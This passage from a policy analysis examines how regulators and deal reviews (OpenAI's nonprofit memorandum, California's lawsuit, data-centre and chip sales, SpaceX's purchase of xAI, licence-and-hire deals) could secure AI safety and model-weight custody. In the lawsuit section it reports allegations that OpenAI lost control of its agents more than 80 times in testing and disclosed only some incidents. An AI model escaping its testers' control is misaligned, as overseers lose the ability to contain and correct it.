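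| Directors consider only the mission on safety (8) | Potentially noncompliant | The rule is in the charter, but incidents such as the Hugging Face attack cast doubt on how the company applies it |
| Committee's approval right (9) | Presumed compliant | OpenAI has disclosed nothing about the contract |
| Power to halt releases (11) | Compliant | Kolter's testimony |
| Staff and resources for the nonprofit (13) | Potentially noncompliant | No sign of dedicated staff for overseeing the company |
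| Second director who serves only the nonprofit (14) | To be determined | OpenAI had named nobody yet |
| Annual public report (17) | To be determined | OpenAI had published none yet |
| Meetings with the attorney general (18) | Presumed compliant | Nothing about them is public |
| Notice before a change of control (19) | Presumed compliant | No known event had triggered it |

The three "presumed" verdicts show how little outsiders can check.

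The finding on staff is probably the most important. The committee's members are part-time directors, and the critics found no public evidence that anyone works for them full-time overseeing the company, although the nonprofit had hired people to give away its money. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". A committee without its own staff has to rely on what the company chooses to tell it. However, the company could be lending the committee staff without announcing it.

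The critics also objected that the two boards overlapped. When they wrote, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter was also a director of the company. In July 2026, David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY joined both boards. Their companies are OpenAI customers. Under paragraph 15, a majority of the company's directors must be independent, but the company's board decides which directors qualify as independent.

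OpenAI met the deadline for a second nonprofit-only director about six weeks early, appointing Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, on 9 September. He also joined the safety committee. Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. The critics' website OpenAI Report Card called the appointment the "bare minimum", since nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still serve on both boards. The criticism is fair about the numbers, but a committee member with technical expertise could matter more than another independent vote.

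The first annual report was due around the end of October 2026, a year after the restructuring. The memorandum requires only that these reports "demonstrate" the company's progress, so OpenAI could comply by describing its charitable grants and the benefits of its products. Not For Private Gain calls for the report to explain when the committee has intervened, what staff it has, and how OpenAI defines a "safety and security" decision. OpenAI has never published that definition, which sets the limits of both the mission-only rule and the committee's approval right.

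A share listing would put the arrangement under more strain. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reported that OpenAI was considering one for 2027. The memorandum doesn't forbid a listing, and selling shares to the public wouldn't necessarily change who controls the company. The nonprofit must approve most new classes of shares that carry votes on directors. But a listed company faces daily pressure over its share price, and so would the nonprofit. The nonprofit's assets were worth $167 billion by December 2026, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), and presumably consist mostly of its stake in the company. Even directors who serve only the nonprofit therefore oversee assets that could lose value if they delayed a major model.

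In May 2026, the coalition that had opposed the restructuring called on Bonta to step in before any listing. Teri Olle of Economic Security California, a member of the coalition, said in an Economic Security Project press release that Bonta needed to "revisit his agreement with OpenAI". The memorandum has no review date, and neither side can end it without the other's written consent. Bonta could ask OpenAI for stronger terms, but he can no longer offer the approval it needed in 2025 in exchange.

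### California's lawsuit

Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, but apparently not for breaking the memorandum. The caption of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, neither of which is a charity law. The complaint's introduction, which doesn't mention the memorandum, accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and of endangering people by using a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous.

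These laws have practical advantages for Bonta. He can prove deception by comparing OpenAI's public statements with what it did, whereas proving a breach of paragraph 8 would require showing what directors were thinking about when they made a decision. The Unfair Competition Law also allows fines of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), while the memorandum has no fines. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Counting each incident as one violation would bring only about $400,000 from the two defendants, though a court might count differently. The orders Bonta wants would matter more, because a judge could require specific safeguards for testing, which the memorandum never did.

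The complaint also suggests that the regular meetings under paragraph 18 did not give Bonta's office the information it needed. OpenAI was supposed to provide "timely information about its operations" before those meetings, but Bonta still had to serve subpoenas. He alleges that OpenAI answered them with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. According to Xinhua, he also alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the 80 or more incidents. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office and will continue to do so. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

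Bonta also sued the Foundation, making the charity a co-defendant with the company it is supposed to oversee. The Foundation's directors now share the company's legal interest in showing that the company's testing was reasonable, which could make it awkward for the safety committee to conclude otherwise.

### Developers that were never charities

Bonta and Jennings could bargain with OpenAI because it wanted to reorganise assets that it had promised to a charitable purpose. Most of its competitors made no such promise. Anthropic and xAI set themselves up as public benefit corporations, which have a public purpose in their charters but belong to their shareholders. Delaware law lets shareholders with a large enough stake, but not members of the public, sue if directors ignore that purpose. If a chipmaker bought Anthropic, neither attorney general could object on the ground that charitable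 assets were changing hands.

State officials could still use the laws that Bonta used in November, which apply to any business. The Federal Trade Commission could also still act. In October 2026 it demanded documents about safety incidents from both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to OpenAI Report Card. These laws apply whether or not there is a transaction, but they don't let officials delay one, so they offer little help in getting promises from a buyer before closing.

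The conditions can apply to a few developers that were never charities, because the safety committee oversees the nonprofit's "controlled affiliates" as well as OpenAI itself. If OpenAI bought a smaller laboratory and kept it as a subsidiary, the committee would oversee the laboratory's models without any new order.

Other reviewers could also copy the structure and use its terms as a starting point for drafting. A European screening authority or a British minister could require a buyer to set up a committee with power over releases, provided that the committee addressed a security risk from the deal. The reviewer would have difficulty finding someone suitable to appoint the members. OpenAI's committee belongs to a parent organisation with a legal duty to the public. An ordinary developer's parent after the deal would be the buyer, whose decisions the committee is meant to check. The reviewer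 would therefore have to give the power of appointment to an outside trustee or keep it for the government, as the US government did for one director of US Steel.

OpenAI's experience may also lead fewer frontier developers to start as charities. OpenAI began as one, and a decade later two states spent more than a year deciding how it could raise money. Anyone founding a frontier developer today can avoid that kind of review by never making it a charity.

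## Sales of data centres, chips and computing contracts

The attorneys general bargained with OpenAI, which tests and releases its own models. Those models run largely in data centres and on machines that other companies own and can sell without any change at OpenAI. Reviewing such a sale could help protect model weights, but it would be a poor way to get models tested, because the company being sold usually has no model to test.

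### A landlord with no model

A company that only owns data centres has no duties under the frontier AI laws of California and New York. Under the EU AI Act, the developer must secure a model's physical infrastructure, even if it rents the data centre. If the data centre is sold and the new owner cuts the number of guards, the developer is still responsible for security and has only its contract to rely on.

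The danger depends on what the owner supplies. Some owners rent out space, electricity and cooling, and tenants install their own servers in locked cages. The owner's staff could still let in an intruder or cut the power. A cloud company also owns the servers and runs the software beneath its customers' programs, so its administrators may be able to copy what the machines are processing. Encryption protects model weights in storage, but chips have to decrypt them to run the model, and protecting them while it runs depends on security features in the hardware.

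### Which reviews apply to which sales

The table covers the four main review systems and gives the most likely ground for each.

| What changes hands | US merger review | EU merger control | CFIUS | UK Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre company | Yes: less choice for tenants, or a buyer that competes with them | Same, if sales are high enough | Foreign buyers only: access to machines and data | Yes: access to machines and data |
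| Chips alone | Usually exempt as an ordinary sale of goods | Only if they form a business with its own sales | Probably not | Yes, if someone uses them in connection with the UK |
| Chip designer | Yes: rivals could lose a supplier | Same, if sales are high enough | Foreign buyers only: loss of designs or supply | Yes: loss of designs or supply |
| Computing contract | Perhaps, if the buyer pays enough for it | Rarely | Not on its own | Perhaps, as a right to use land or machines |

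The EU's new screening law extends to foreign purchases of companies that develop the semiconductor technologies it lists, and of data-centre companies classed as critical.

When someone buys a data-centre company, security reviewers can reasonably ask who will control access to its data centres. PYMNTS's *National Security Concerns Are Shaping AI Infrastructure Development* (2026), which summarises an analysis by the law firm Morgan Lewis, predicts that CFIUS will look hardest at sites with advanced computing technology or large stores of sensitive data. A merger authority might object if the buyer owned part of an AI developer whose rivals rented space in the data centres, because the buyer could raise the rivals' rents or learn how much computing power they planned to use.

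When one American landlord sells a data centre to another, regulators mostly don't review its security. According to Law360's *Digital Realty Pays $3.5B For Blackstone Data Center Shares*, Digital Realty is buying a stake in three data centres in northern Virginia that are fully leased to very large cloud companies. That sale is outside CFIUS's remit, and the antitrust agencies have no reason to ask about the data centres' security.

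Selling AI chips separately from a business rarely puts model weights at risk. The chips' memory loses its contents when the power goes off, so if the seller keeps or wipes the storage drives, the buyer does not get the previous user's model. The concern is how the buyer will use the chips, which the United States handles mainly through export controls.

US export controls can still apply to a chip after it leaves the United States. A licence names the user and may set conditions, and transferring the chip to another user in the same foreign country can require new permission. If a buyer instead acquires the foreign company that owns the chips, the chips stay where they are and their legal user does not change. The rules partly cover this case, because some restrictions depend on where the user's ultimate parent has its headquarters. A Chinese group that bought a Malaysian data-centre company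 could therefore make it subject to licensing requirements that did not apply under its previous owners. A sale of chips inside the United States is not an export, so the buyer normally inherits no licence terms.

A chip designer's products affect the security of model weights, even if the designer never holds any. Designers create the features that protect a model while it runs, and they often control the digital keys that let a chip accept new low-level software. A careless owner could lose those keys or stop fixing security flaws. A screening authority could require a foreign buyer to guard the keys and keep issuing fixes, which would protect many developers at once. A buyer may avoid review by licensing the designs and hiring the engineers instead of buying the company, as Nvidia did with Groq.

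Long-term computing contracts can be worth billions of dollars, and a developer in financial trouble might want to transfer one. The new customer would get computing time but not the developer's model weights. CFIUS could not normally object, because a contract to use computers is not an interest in an American business. The UK Act reaches further because its rule on rights to use assets also covers land and movable property. Ministers could arguably call in the transfer of a lease on a data hall or of a contract that reserves particular servers. In most cases the main check is the computing provider, whose consent the contract may require. If a buyer acquires the whole developer, the contract usually stays with the developer, and the provider has no say unless it negotiated one.

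### Three purchases and one published condition

The Abu Dhabi fund MGX, BlackRock's Global Infrastructure Partners and the AI Infrastructure Partnership completed their purchase of Aligned Data Centers in July 2026, at a value of about $40 billion including debt. Aligned's portfolio has 51 campuses, with more than 6.4 gigawatts of capacity built or planned (Aligned Data Centers, 2026). BlackRock and MGX founded the AI Infrastructure Partnership with Microsoft and Nvidia, and its main financial backers include Kuwait's sovereign wealth fund and Singapore's state investor Temasek, according to an October 2025 press release on Kirkland & Ellis's website.

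That release said the deal needed regulatory approvals, but the closing statement doesn't name any reviewers or conditions. It promises that Aligned will keep its managers, its Dallas headquarters and its "operational independence", but doesn't mention tenants' data or who may enter the buildings. CFIUS may have reviewed MGX's part in the deal, but any agreement it made would be confidential. Merger authorities also have reason to consider the buyers' backers. Microsoft, one of them, trains its own models, so a rival developer renting from Aligned might want to know what its landlord's investors can see.

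The FTC had opened an in-depth competition investigation into SoftBank's $6.5 billion purchase of Ampere, which designs processors for data-centre servers, by July 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *SoftBank’s Ampere Takeover Faces Closer Scrutiny From FTC* (2025). SoftBank also controls Arm, whose technology Ampere and its competitors use, so the FTC may have worried about how SoftBank would treat those competitors, but it did not explain its reasons publicly. It ended the review in early November (Bloomberg Government's *SoftBank’s $6.5 Billion Deal for Chip Firm Ampere Wins FTC Nod* (2025) reported the notice), and SoftBank closed the deal on 25 November. Neither the Bloomberg Government report nor SoftBank's closing announcement mentions a remedy.

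DigitalBridge is harder to fit into any of the four categories. SoftBank bought it on 30 September 2026 for about $3.1 billion, or $4 billion including debt. It is an investment manager with about $108 billion of assets, and its funds own large stakes in the data-centre companies Vantage, Switch and DataBank and in the fibre network Zayo. Its chief executive, Marc Ganzi, told the *Financial Times* that Masayoshi Son, who runs SoftBank, wants to control AI models through OpenAI shares, chips through Arm, and power and data centres through DigitalBridge. *SoftBank completes $3.1bn purchase of DigitalBridge* (Baldock, 2026) adds that SoftBank is planning its own American business renting out computing power. A developer that competes with OpenAI could end up renting data-centre space from a company whose new parent is an investor in OpenAI.

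The proxy statement that DigitalBridge sent its shareholders lists antitrust approvals in the United States, the EU and three other countries, investment screening in 14 countries including the UK, and consents from American telecoms and energy regulators. The merger agreement also barred closing without CFIUS approval, so the committee presumably cleared the deal, but whether it imposed terms is not public. MLex's *SoftBank, DigitalBridge received early termination of HSR waiting period March 11* (2026) reports that the American antitrust waiting period ended early, on 11 March. Singapore's telecoms regulator, IMDA, unconditionally approved the part it reviewed.

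The one published security condition came from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator. Zayo, which owns a quarter of an undersea cable between the United States and Canada, was already covered by a security agreement that its parent had signed with the government in May 2026 because of an earlier purchase. The agreement did not cover SoftBank. In the FCC's *Streamlined International Applications Accepted For Filing* (2026), SoftBank agrees, together with DigitalBridge, to take on the obligations that apply to Zayo's indirect owners. The FCC's *Actions Taken Under Submarine Cable Landing License Act* (2026) then made compliance a condition of approving the transfer. The condition binds Zayo, DigitalBridge and the company SoftBank used for the purchase, and a breach can end the authorisation.

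In this case a regulator made a new owner answer for a duty that existed before the sale, which is almost exactly what a safety reviewer would want to do. The companies asked for the condition, and accepting the old terms probably saved them time, because the Justice Department cited their commitment when it told the FCC that a further security review was unnecessary. But the condition concerns a fibre network and does nothing for the tenants of Vantage, Switch or DataBank. It also worked because Zayo needs the FCC's permission to transfer its interest in the cable, and American data centres generally have no equivalent federal licence.

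The FCC's choice of parties is worth copying. DigitalBridge shares control of Zayo with the Swedish investor EQT, and each nominates four of the 13 people who run it. Because SoftBank could not direct Zayo on its own, a promise from SoftBank alone would not have bound Zayo. A reviewer that wanted to protect model weights in a jointly owned data centre would likewise need the operating company's signature.

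SoftBank's contract also let it refuse to close if a regulator attached a "burdensome condition" to a required approval. If a reviewer had asked for expensive security work at every data centre in DigitalBridge's funds, SoftBank might therefore have been able to abandon the deal.

### What a new owner could take on

Some useful terms already exist as duties, although often for someone other than the data centre's owner.

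| Term | Existing duty | What would be new |
|---|---|---|
| Physical and network security | Contracts; EU cyber-security law for many operators; the AI Act for providers of the most powerful models | A public duty on American landlords to keep the standard they had before the sale |
| Tenant isolation | Mostly contracts | A ban on the buyer or its other companies seeing tenants' systems or usage records |
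| Notice to the developer before ownership changes | Only if the lease requires it | A right to notice, with time to move the weights |
| Customer checks | Export-control rules, where they apply | Checks on every large customer, including American ones |
| Chip-location records | Exporters keep records of their shipments | A register of chips at each site, which the buyer must maintain |
| Export-licence terms | Apply to licensed chips abroad | A signed acceptance from the new owner before closing |

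Security and isolation requirements are the easiest to justify in investment screening, just as requirements for custody of model weights are when a developer is being sold. Isolation could also be a merger remedy when the buyer competes with a tenant of the data centre. The rule would have to cover staff as well as data, because an engineer who moves from the data centre operator to the buyer's AI business takes their knowledge with them.

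A few months' notice of a sale would probably help developers most relative to the burden it imposes, because they could inspect the buyer's plans or leave. Some customers had a stronger right in DigitalBridge's sale to SoftBank. American law treats a change in who controls an investment adviser as an "assignment" of its contracts, which generally needs the consent of clients, such as pension funds. SoftBank did not have to close unless clients paying at least 85% of the relevant fees agreed. The closing conditions in the proxy statement include no such role for the data centres' tenants, so a developer with its weights in one of the buildings had to rely on its lease. Giving tenants a veto would go too far in many sales, since one customer could hold up a deal worth billions.

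Customer checks are becoming stricter independently of deal review. According to PYMNTS, companies can break export rules if they have "reason to know" that someone will misuse or divert the technology, and a customer's signed assurance may not be enough. They may have to examine how a customer is financed and how it allocates its computing time. Those rules still apply after a deal, but a new owner can weaken the compliance team. A condition of approval could require the new owner to keep funding that team and the seller to hand over its files on past customers and those it turned away.

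A register of chips would be a bigger step. It would help an inspector notice if machines left a site, but it couldn't show what anyone ran on them. The Commerce Department has authority over technology supply chains involving hostile countries and has considered rules for data centres. As of June 2026 it had not finalised any, so a reviewer could not cite them as a standard.

### When nothing changes hands

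All these terms protect a particular data centre, but a developer can move its model to another one. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which a connection of 10 gigabits per second can carry in about 13 minutes. A developer that objected to the data centre's new owner could therefore move its weights long before it settled a dispute over the lease. That may be the safest response, but the reviewer's condition would then apply to a data centre that no longer held the model, and the owner of the next one would have made no such commitments.

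A buyer can avoid review by renting computing power instead of buying a data centre. A foreign company that could not get approval to buy a data centre in Texas might lease thousands of its chips for five years. It would acquire no American business, and the chips would stay in the country. Export controls might still stop the provider if it had reason to know that the customer planned a prohibited use. PYMNTS also describes a bill in Congress that would extend regulators' authority over remote access. But without a sale, neither CFIUS nor a merger authority would ordinarily have a deal to attach conditions to.

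## Deals that fall outside review

Renting computing power avoids review because nobody acquires a company. Control of a frontier developer, or of most of what makes it valuable, can also change hands without any authority approving the deal first. This can happen when one person already controls both companies, when a buyer licenses a developer's technology and hires its staff, or when a supplier gains influence through a minority stake and contracts. Security screening could cover some of these deals that merger control could not, but mostly when the investor is foreign.

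### SpaceX and xAI

On 2 February 2026, SpaceX bought the frontier developer xAI in exchange for shares. Elon Musk ran both companies, and the deal valued them together at $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI Merger Poses Bigger Threat to OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). *The $1.25 Trillion Deal That Skipped the Line* (Patel, 2026) describes the deal as a triangular merger. SpaceX created an empty subsidiary, which merged into xAI and disappeared, leaving xAI wholly owned by SpaceX. xAI therefore kept its own contracts, debts and legal duties. The lawyer Gary Simon explains in Hughes Hubbard's *Gary Simon Discusses with Reuters Triangular Merger of SpaceX and xAI* that the parent in such a deal does not necessarily take on the target's earlier liabilities.

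A deal of this size would normally require a filing under the Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act and a waiting period. But a federal rule, 16 CFR 802.30, exempts a deal if the buyer and the company it is buying belong to the same "person". Here, a person means whoever is at the top of a corporate group, together with everything they control. If Musk was at the top of both groups, he was legally both the buyer and the seller, and the companies did not have to file.

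The exemption uses a narrow test of control. For a corporation, the person at the top must hold at least 50% of the voting securities. In one case, a company planned to buy 54.3% of a second company and, at the same time, sell it a wholly owned business. FTC staff said the company had to file for the 54.3% stake but that the sale of the business was exempt, even though outsiders would own nearly half of its new parent. A contractual right to appoint half the directors counts as control elsewhere in the same rules, but it is not enough for this exemption. FTC staff confirmed this in 2021 and had given the same answer in 2012 about an investor with roughly 40% of the voting securities. These are informal staff views, not rulings by the Commission.

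Musk easily met the test at SpaceX. Patel says Musk held 79% of the votes at the time of the merger, and the company's listing documents showed 85.1% in May, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). Patel describes Musk's stake in xAI only as controlling. If Musk held less than half of xAI's votes, the exemption would not have applied, regardless of how much control he had in practice.

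When Patel wrote in February 2026, neither company had publicly confirmed whether it had filed, and the later evidence is indirect. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the merger as one "between entities under common control", but does so to explain the company's accounts. In March, Tesla got clearance to convert its investment in xAI into a small stake in SpaceX. According to Bloomberg's *Tesla Converts xAI Investment Into SpaceX Stake Ahead of IPO* (2026), the FTC's records list Musk as the seller, presumably because the rules treat him as SpaceX's ultimate owner. PYMNTS reported that in June the records listed him as the buyer of another company, Mesh Optical Technologies. This evidence is consistent with the exemption but doesn't prove that the companies used it. If they did, federal officials vetted Tesla's small stake in SpaceX but not the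 transfer of a frontier developer.

The exemption for mergers between companies that the same person already controls makes sense for competition, because such a merger can hardly reduce rivalry between them. It makes less sense for safety, because a merger can change a developer's managers, budget and staff even if the same shareholder stays in charge.

### xAI after the merger

Jimmy Ba, the co-founder who led research and safety at xAI, announced his departure eight days after the merger. By then, six of the 12 founders had left, according to Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026). Musk wrote in March that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up". An investor group later complained to the securities regulator that SpaceX's prospectus omitted both this statement and the departures (Bloomberg, *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI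 Omissions*, 2026). A SpaceX vice president who had led engineering at Starlink, its satellite business, took over most of xAI's engineering.

One former employee told The Verge that there was "zero safety whatsoever" at xAI, according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. Several people who left were using money from the merger to start their own companies, so the deal may have made it easier for experienced staff to leave.

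However, the complaints about safety began before the merger. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, alleges in a lawsuit that the company fired him in September 2025 for raising concerns about its chatbot, Grok (Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026)). xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and received a failing grade in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), but that ranking can't show whether the merger caused the drop.

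xAI also rewrote its safety framework. In the version dated 30 December 2025, xAI (2025) named the tests it used and set two numerical limits for releasing a model. The model had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. It also had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. The version that xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June 2026 contains neither limit and names no tests. Instead, the company decides whether the risks are acceptable after considering all the evidence.

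In other ways the new framework is stronger. xAI now promises a full risk assessment at least once a year and has added large-scale manipulation to the dangers it assesses. In the old version, xAI claimed only enough security to stop theft by a "motivated non-state actor". The new one also lists insiders and state-sponsored attackers among the threats xAI must plan for. Much of the new wording follows the EU's code of practice, so xAI might have made these changes anyway. A condition requiring SpaceX to keep the December framework word for word would have preserved the numerical limits, one of them very loose, and the weaker security standard.

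xAI still had legal duties after the merger. MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026) reports that SpaceX told investors its new subsidiary faced regulatory risk under the EU AI Act and the frontier AI laws of California and New York. None of those laws stopped xAI from rewriting its framework.

Security screening would not have filled the gap. Patel suggests that CFIUS could have opened a case itself, citing SpaceX's classified contracts and reports of Chinese investors in the company. But even then, CFIUS can review a deal only if a foreign investor acquires a reviewable interest, and the buyer here was American. British ministers could have examined any qualifying xAI business in the UK, but only for national security risks. The EU's new screening law exempts most restructurings that leave the ultimate owners unchanged.

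SpaceX later planned to buy Cursor, a company Musk did not already control. Before that purchase, xAI told its staff, on antitrust grounds, to stop mixing with Cursor's employees, according to The Next Web's *xAI told staff to stop mingling with Cursor employees*. The xAI deal may have avoided such a pause, which also helps a safety reviewer because it keeps the seller's team and systems separate while officials examine the deal.

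### Microsoft and Inflection

A company can hire most of a developer's staff and license its technology without buying the developer itself, in a licence-and-hire deal often called an acquihire. In March 2024, Microsoft agreed to pay the chatbot developer Inflection about $650 million for access to its models, and hired most of its staff. Inflection remained a separate company and could license its technology to others.

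Authorities took different approaches to deciding whether Microsoft's deal with Inflection was a merger. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can review a deal only if two "enterprises" cease to be distinct. According to the law firm Weil, the CMA decided that Inflection's employees, their know-how and the licence together amounted to an enterprise because they let Microsoft continue part of Inflection's earlier work. The CMA cleared the deal after an initial investigation, finding that Inflection was not a strong competitor in chatbots or the models behind them.

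Germany's Federal Cartel Office also regarded the deal as a merger, but concluded in November 2024 that Inflection had too little business in Germany for a review. The European Commission's case ended when the member states withdrew their requests. Brazil's competition authority, CADE, ordered a review even though the deal fell below the revenue thresholds for compulsory filing. It used its discretion under article 88(7) of Brazil's competition law, reasoning that the deal was economically much like a conventional acquisition, as Vaithyanathan describes.

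In 2024, the US FTC opened an investigation into whether Microsoft had structured its deal with Inflection AI to avoid review. The HSR Act covers purchases of shares or assets, not the hiring of employees. FTC staff have traditionally treated an exclusive licence to intellectual property as an asset purchase, but not a non-exclusive licence. A buyer can therefore avoid filing by leaving the seller free to license the same technology to others. The buyer may lose little by doing so if the seller no longer has the staff to improve the technology.

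A licence-and-hire deal can separate a developer's safety promises from the people who know how to keep them. Both companies may hold copies of the weights afterwards, while the researchers who tested the model work for the buyer and the legal duties stay with the seller. Inflection signed the Seoul safety commitments in May 2024, two months after Microsoft announced it was hiring Inflection's team. Microsoft signed them too, so those researchers still worked for a company that had promised to publish a safety framework. A buyer that had not signed could have hired the same people without taking on those commitments.

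The seller may also be too weak to meet its duties. In June 2025, Meta paid more than $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and hired its chief executive. According to a letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026), Scale cut 200 employees within weeks and lost its largest customer, Google. A frontier developer in a similar position would still have to secure its models, but with less money and fewer specialists.

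If the buyer were foreign, a security authority might have power to act where a merger authority could not. The UK Act covers licences, so ministers could call in the deal and restrict how the buyer copied or used the weights. CFIUS would have a better case than in a sale of weights alone, because the buyer would also be taking the staff who made the technology a working business. The buyer could argue that it had left behind the company, its customers and its equipment. The EU's screening law probably would not apply, since a licensee gets no part in managing the European company. No reviewer could force the seller's safety researchers to stay in their jobs.

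### Nvidia, Groq and the American response

Nvidia used the same structure for a much larger deal in December 2025. It agreed to pay $20 billion for a non-exclusive licence to the technology of Groq, which designs chips for running AI models, and hired Groq's founder, president and other staff. The safety concern would be whether Groq still had enough engineers to fix security flaws in chips its customers were already using, since the deal involved no frontier model's weights. CFIUS could not review the deal because Nvidia is American.

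In a January 2026 interview about such deals, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said the agency was "beginning to look very closely at how these things work" and might issue guidance, according to Mintz's *AI Acquihires Under Fire*. He said no single rule could decide when hiring a team becomes an acquisition of assets, and he doubted that formal rulemaking was necessarily the best answer.

In a letter on 4 February, three Democratic senators asked the FTC and the Justice Department to "block or reverse" such deals if they broke antitrust law. The senators listed earlier inquiries into Microsoft's deal with Inflection, Amazon's with Adept and Google's with Character.AI. They also cited an anti-avoidance rule, 16 CFR 801.90, which requires officials to disregard any device companies use to avoid the HSR Act and to look at the substance of the transaction.

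That rule might catch a deal in which the licence gave the buyer everything of value and the seller closed soon afterwards. It would be harder to apply if the seller kept trading. The buyer could then say it chose the structure for a commercial reason, and not just to avoid filing, because it wanted the engineers quickly and had no use for the rest of the business. Early in 2026, Mintz found little public guidance or litigation directly addressing licence-and-hire deals in AI, and doubted whether an administration keen to promote AI would turn closer scrutiny into enforcement.

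### Stakes and supply contracts

An investor or supplier can gain power over a developer without moving its staff or assets. British merger law recognises three levels of control. The lowest is material influence, the ability to affect a company's commercial policy. The next is de facto control, the ability to determine that policy in practice, even without a majority of the votes. Moving up a level can count as a new merger.

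The CMA's review of Microsoft and OpenAI therefore depended on the difference between material influence and de facto control. The CMA considered that Microsoft had acquired material influence in 2019, so it examined whether that influence had since become de facto control. The review began in December 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman. In March 2025, the CMA decided that Microsoft still lacked de facto control.

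In its review of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, the UK Competition and Markets Authority relied heavily on signs that OpenAI had become less dependent on Microsoft. OpenAI had raised money from other investors, obtained a bank credit facility and renegotiated its contract for computing power. Microsoft had exchanged its exclusive right to supply that power for a right of first refusal, which let OpenAI build data centres with Oracle, SoftBank and MGX. Vaithyanathan points out that in October 2025 Microsoft gave up the right of first refusal too and disclosed a stake of about 27%. A 15-month review may end in a decision on an arrangement that the companies are already replacing.

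The table shows the five AI partnerships that the CMA investigated.

| Partnership | Could the CMA review it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–OpenAI | No | Material influence had not grown into de facto control |
| Microsoft–Mistral | No | Microsoft had no material influence |
| Microsoft–Inflection | Yes; cleared | Staff, know-how and licence amounted to an enterprise |
| Amazon–Anthropic | No | Anthropic's UK business was too small |
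| Google–Anthropic | No | Non-exclusive contracts gave Google no material influence |

In the Mistral decision, the CMA explained when a contract could give a company material influence over a developer even without a large shareholding, such as when an exclusive supply agreement locks the developer in or the developer comes to depend on a distribution agreement. Google's contracts with Anthropic did not meet that standard because Anthropic remained free to buy computing power and sell its models elsewhere.

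In these partnerships, the developer keeps its staff and its legal duties. But a cloud provider may store the weights, and a licence may let the provider use them. Vaithyanathan adds that a supplier can learn about a developer's plans from the developer's bills and access to its board. An influential investor could also press for an earlier release or a smaller testing budget. If the developer agreed, there would be no new acquisition for a merger authority to review.

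Security screening extends furthest beyond merger control for minority investments, because the British, American and EU regimes can each review some of them. But CFIUS, the American screening body, could not have reviewed Microsoft, Amazon and Google's investments in OpenAI and Anthropic, because all three investors are American.

By August 2026, according to Vaithyanathan, authorities in four jurisdictions had reviewed eight deals linking leading AI laboratories to large technology companies and had found nearly all of them outside merger law. This slightly overstates the gap in coverage, because the UK reviewed the Inflection deal on its merits and the European Commission fully reviewed Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, which Brazil placed outside its rules.

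### Late challenges and wider triggers

Defenders of the current rules can reply that authorities can still challenge a deal nobody filed. The HSR Act governs only notification, as Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026) explains, so American agencies could still challenge SpaceX's purchase of xAI under the Clayton Act. Patel thinks they might have a case if SpaceX builds data centres in orbit and denies rival developers access to them, though he doubts a court would act on such a speculative market today. Brazil's order shows that an authority can also call in a deal below its thresholds.

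The CMA has also found ways to act late. It normally has four months to refer a deal for an in-depth investigation, starting from the deal's completion or from when the important facts become public. Google's 2023 investments in Anthropic were widely reported, but the CMA did not send its first inquiry until June 2024. According to Weil, the CMA argued that the four-month period had restarted because the companies had signed a new version of an unpublished side letter. Weil objects that the letter appeared not to matter to the final decision, and warns that the same argument could reopen other partnerships to review.

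A late challenge to a deal can still restore competition, such as by making the buyer sell a business. It does less for safety if the buyer has already copied the weights. Undoing a deal also becomes harder with time. SpaceX, for example, listed its shares in June 2026 and raised $75 billion from investors, who would now bear part of the cost of separating xAI.

Governments could instead require companies to notify regulators of more minority stakes, licences and supply contracts in advance. Vaithyanathan accepts that a test broad enough to catch scattered influence would also catch ordinary investment. A small laboratory might lose a funding round while officials decided whether the investor had too much influence. The CMA's four reviews that ended for lack of jurisdiction took two to 15 months. The UK government announced in March 2025 that it would consult on making the material influence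 test more predictable.

Widening the trigger for review would also not change the legal test, which concerns competition. The CMA had jurisdiction over Microsoft's deal with Inflection but found no competition problem that would justify imposing conditions. It would have reached the same result even if Microsoft had planned to dismiss everyone who tested the models.

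## Writing the conditions, with a worked example

An authority that has grounds to act still needs terms that a buyer can follow and an inspector can check. "The buyer shall maintain appropriate safety practices" is too vague to follow or check. A usable condition specifies which facts the companies must supply before clearance, what the buyer must do, what evidence will prove the buyer has done it, which later events reopen the matter, and when the duty ends.

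Weight custody fits this pattern best and safety commitments worst. An authority can define an evaluation duty almost as precisely as a custody duty, but checking it properly takes longer than many reviews last. The terms below are proposals that no merger or screening authority is publicly known to have imposed on a frontier developer.

### Weight custody

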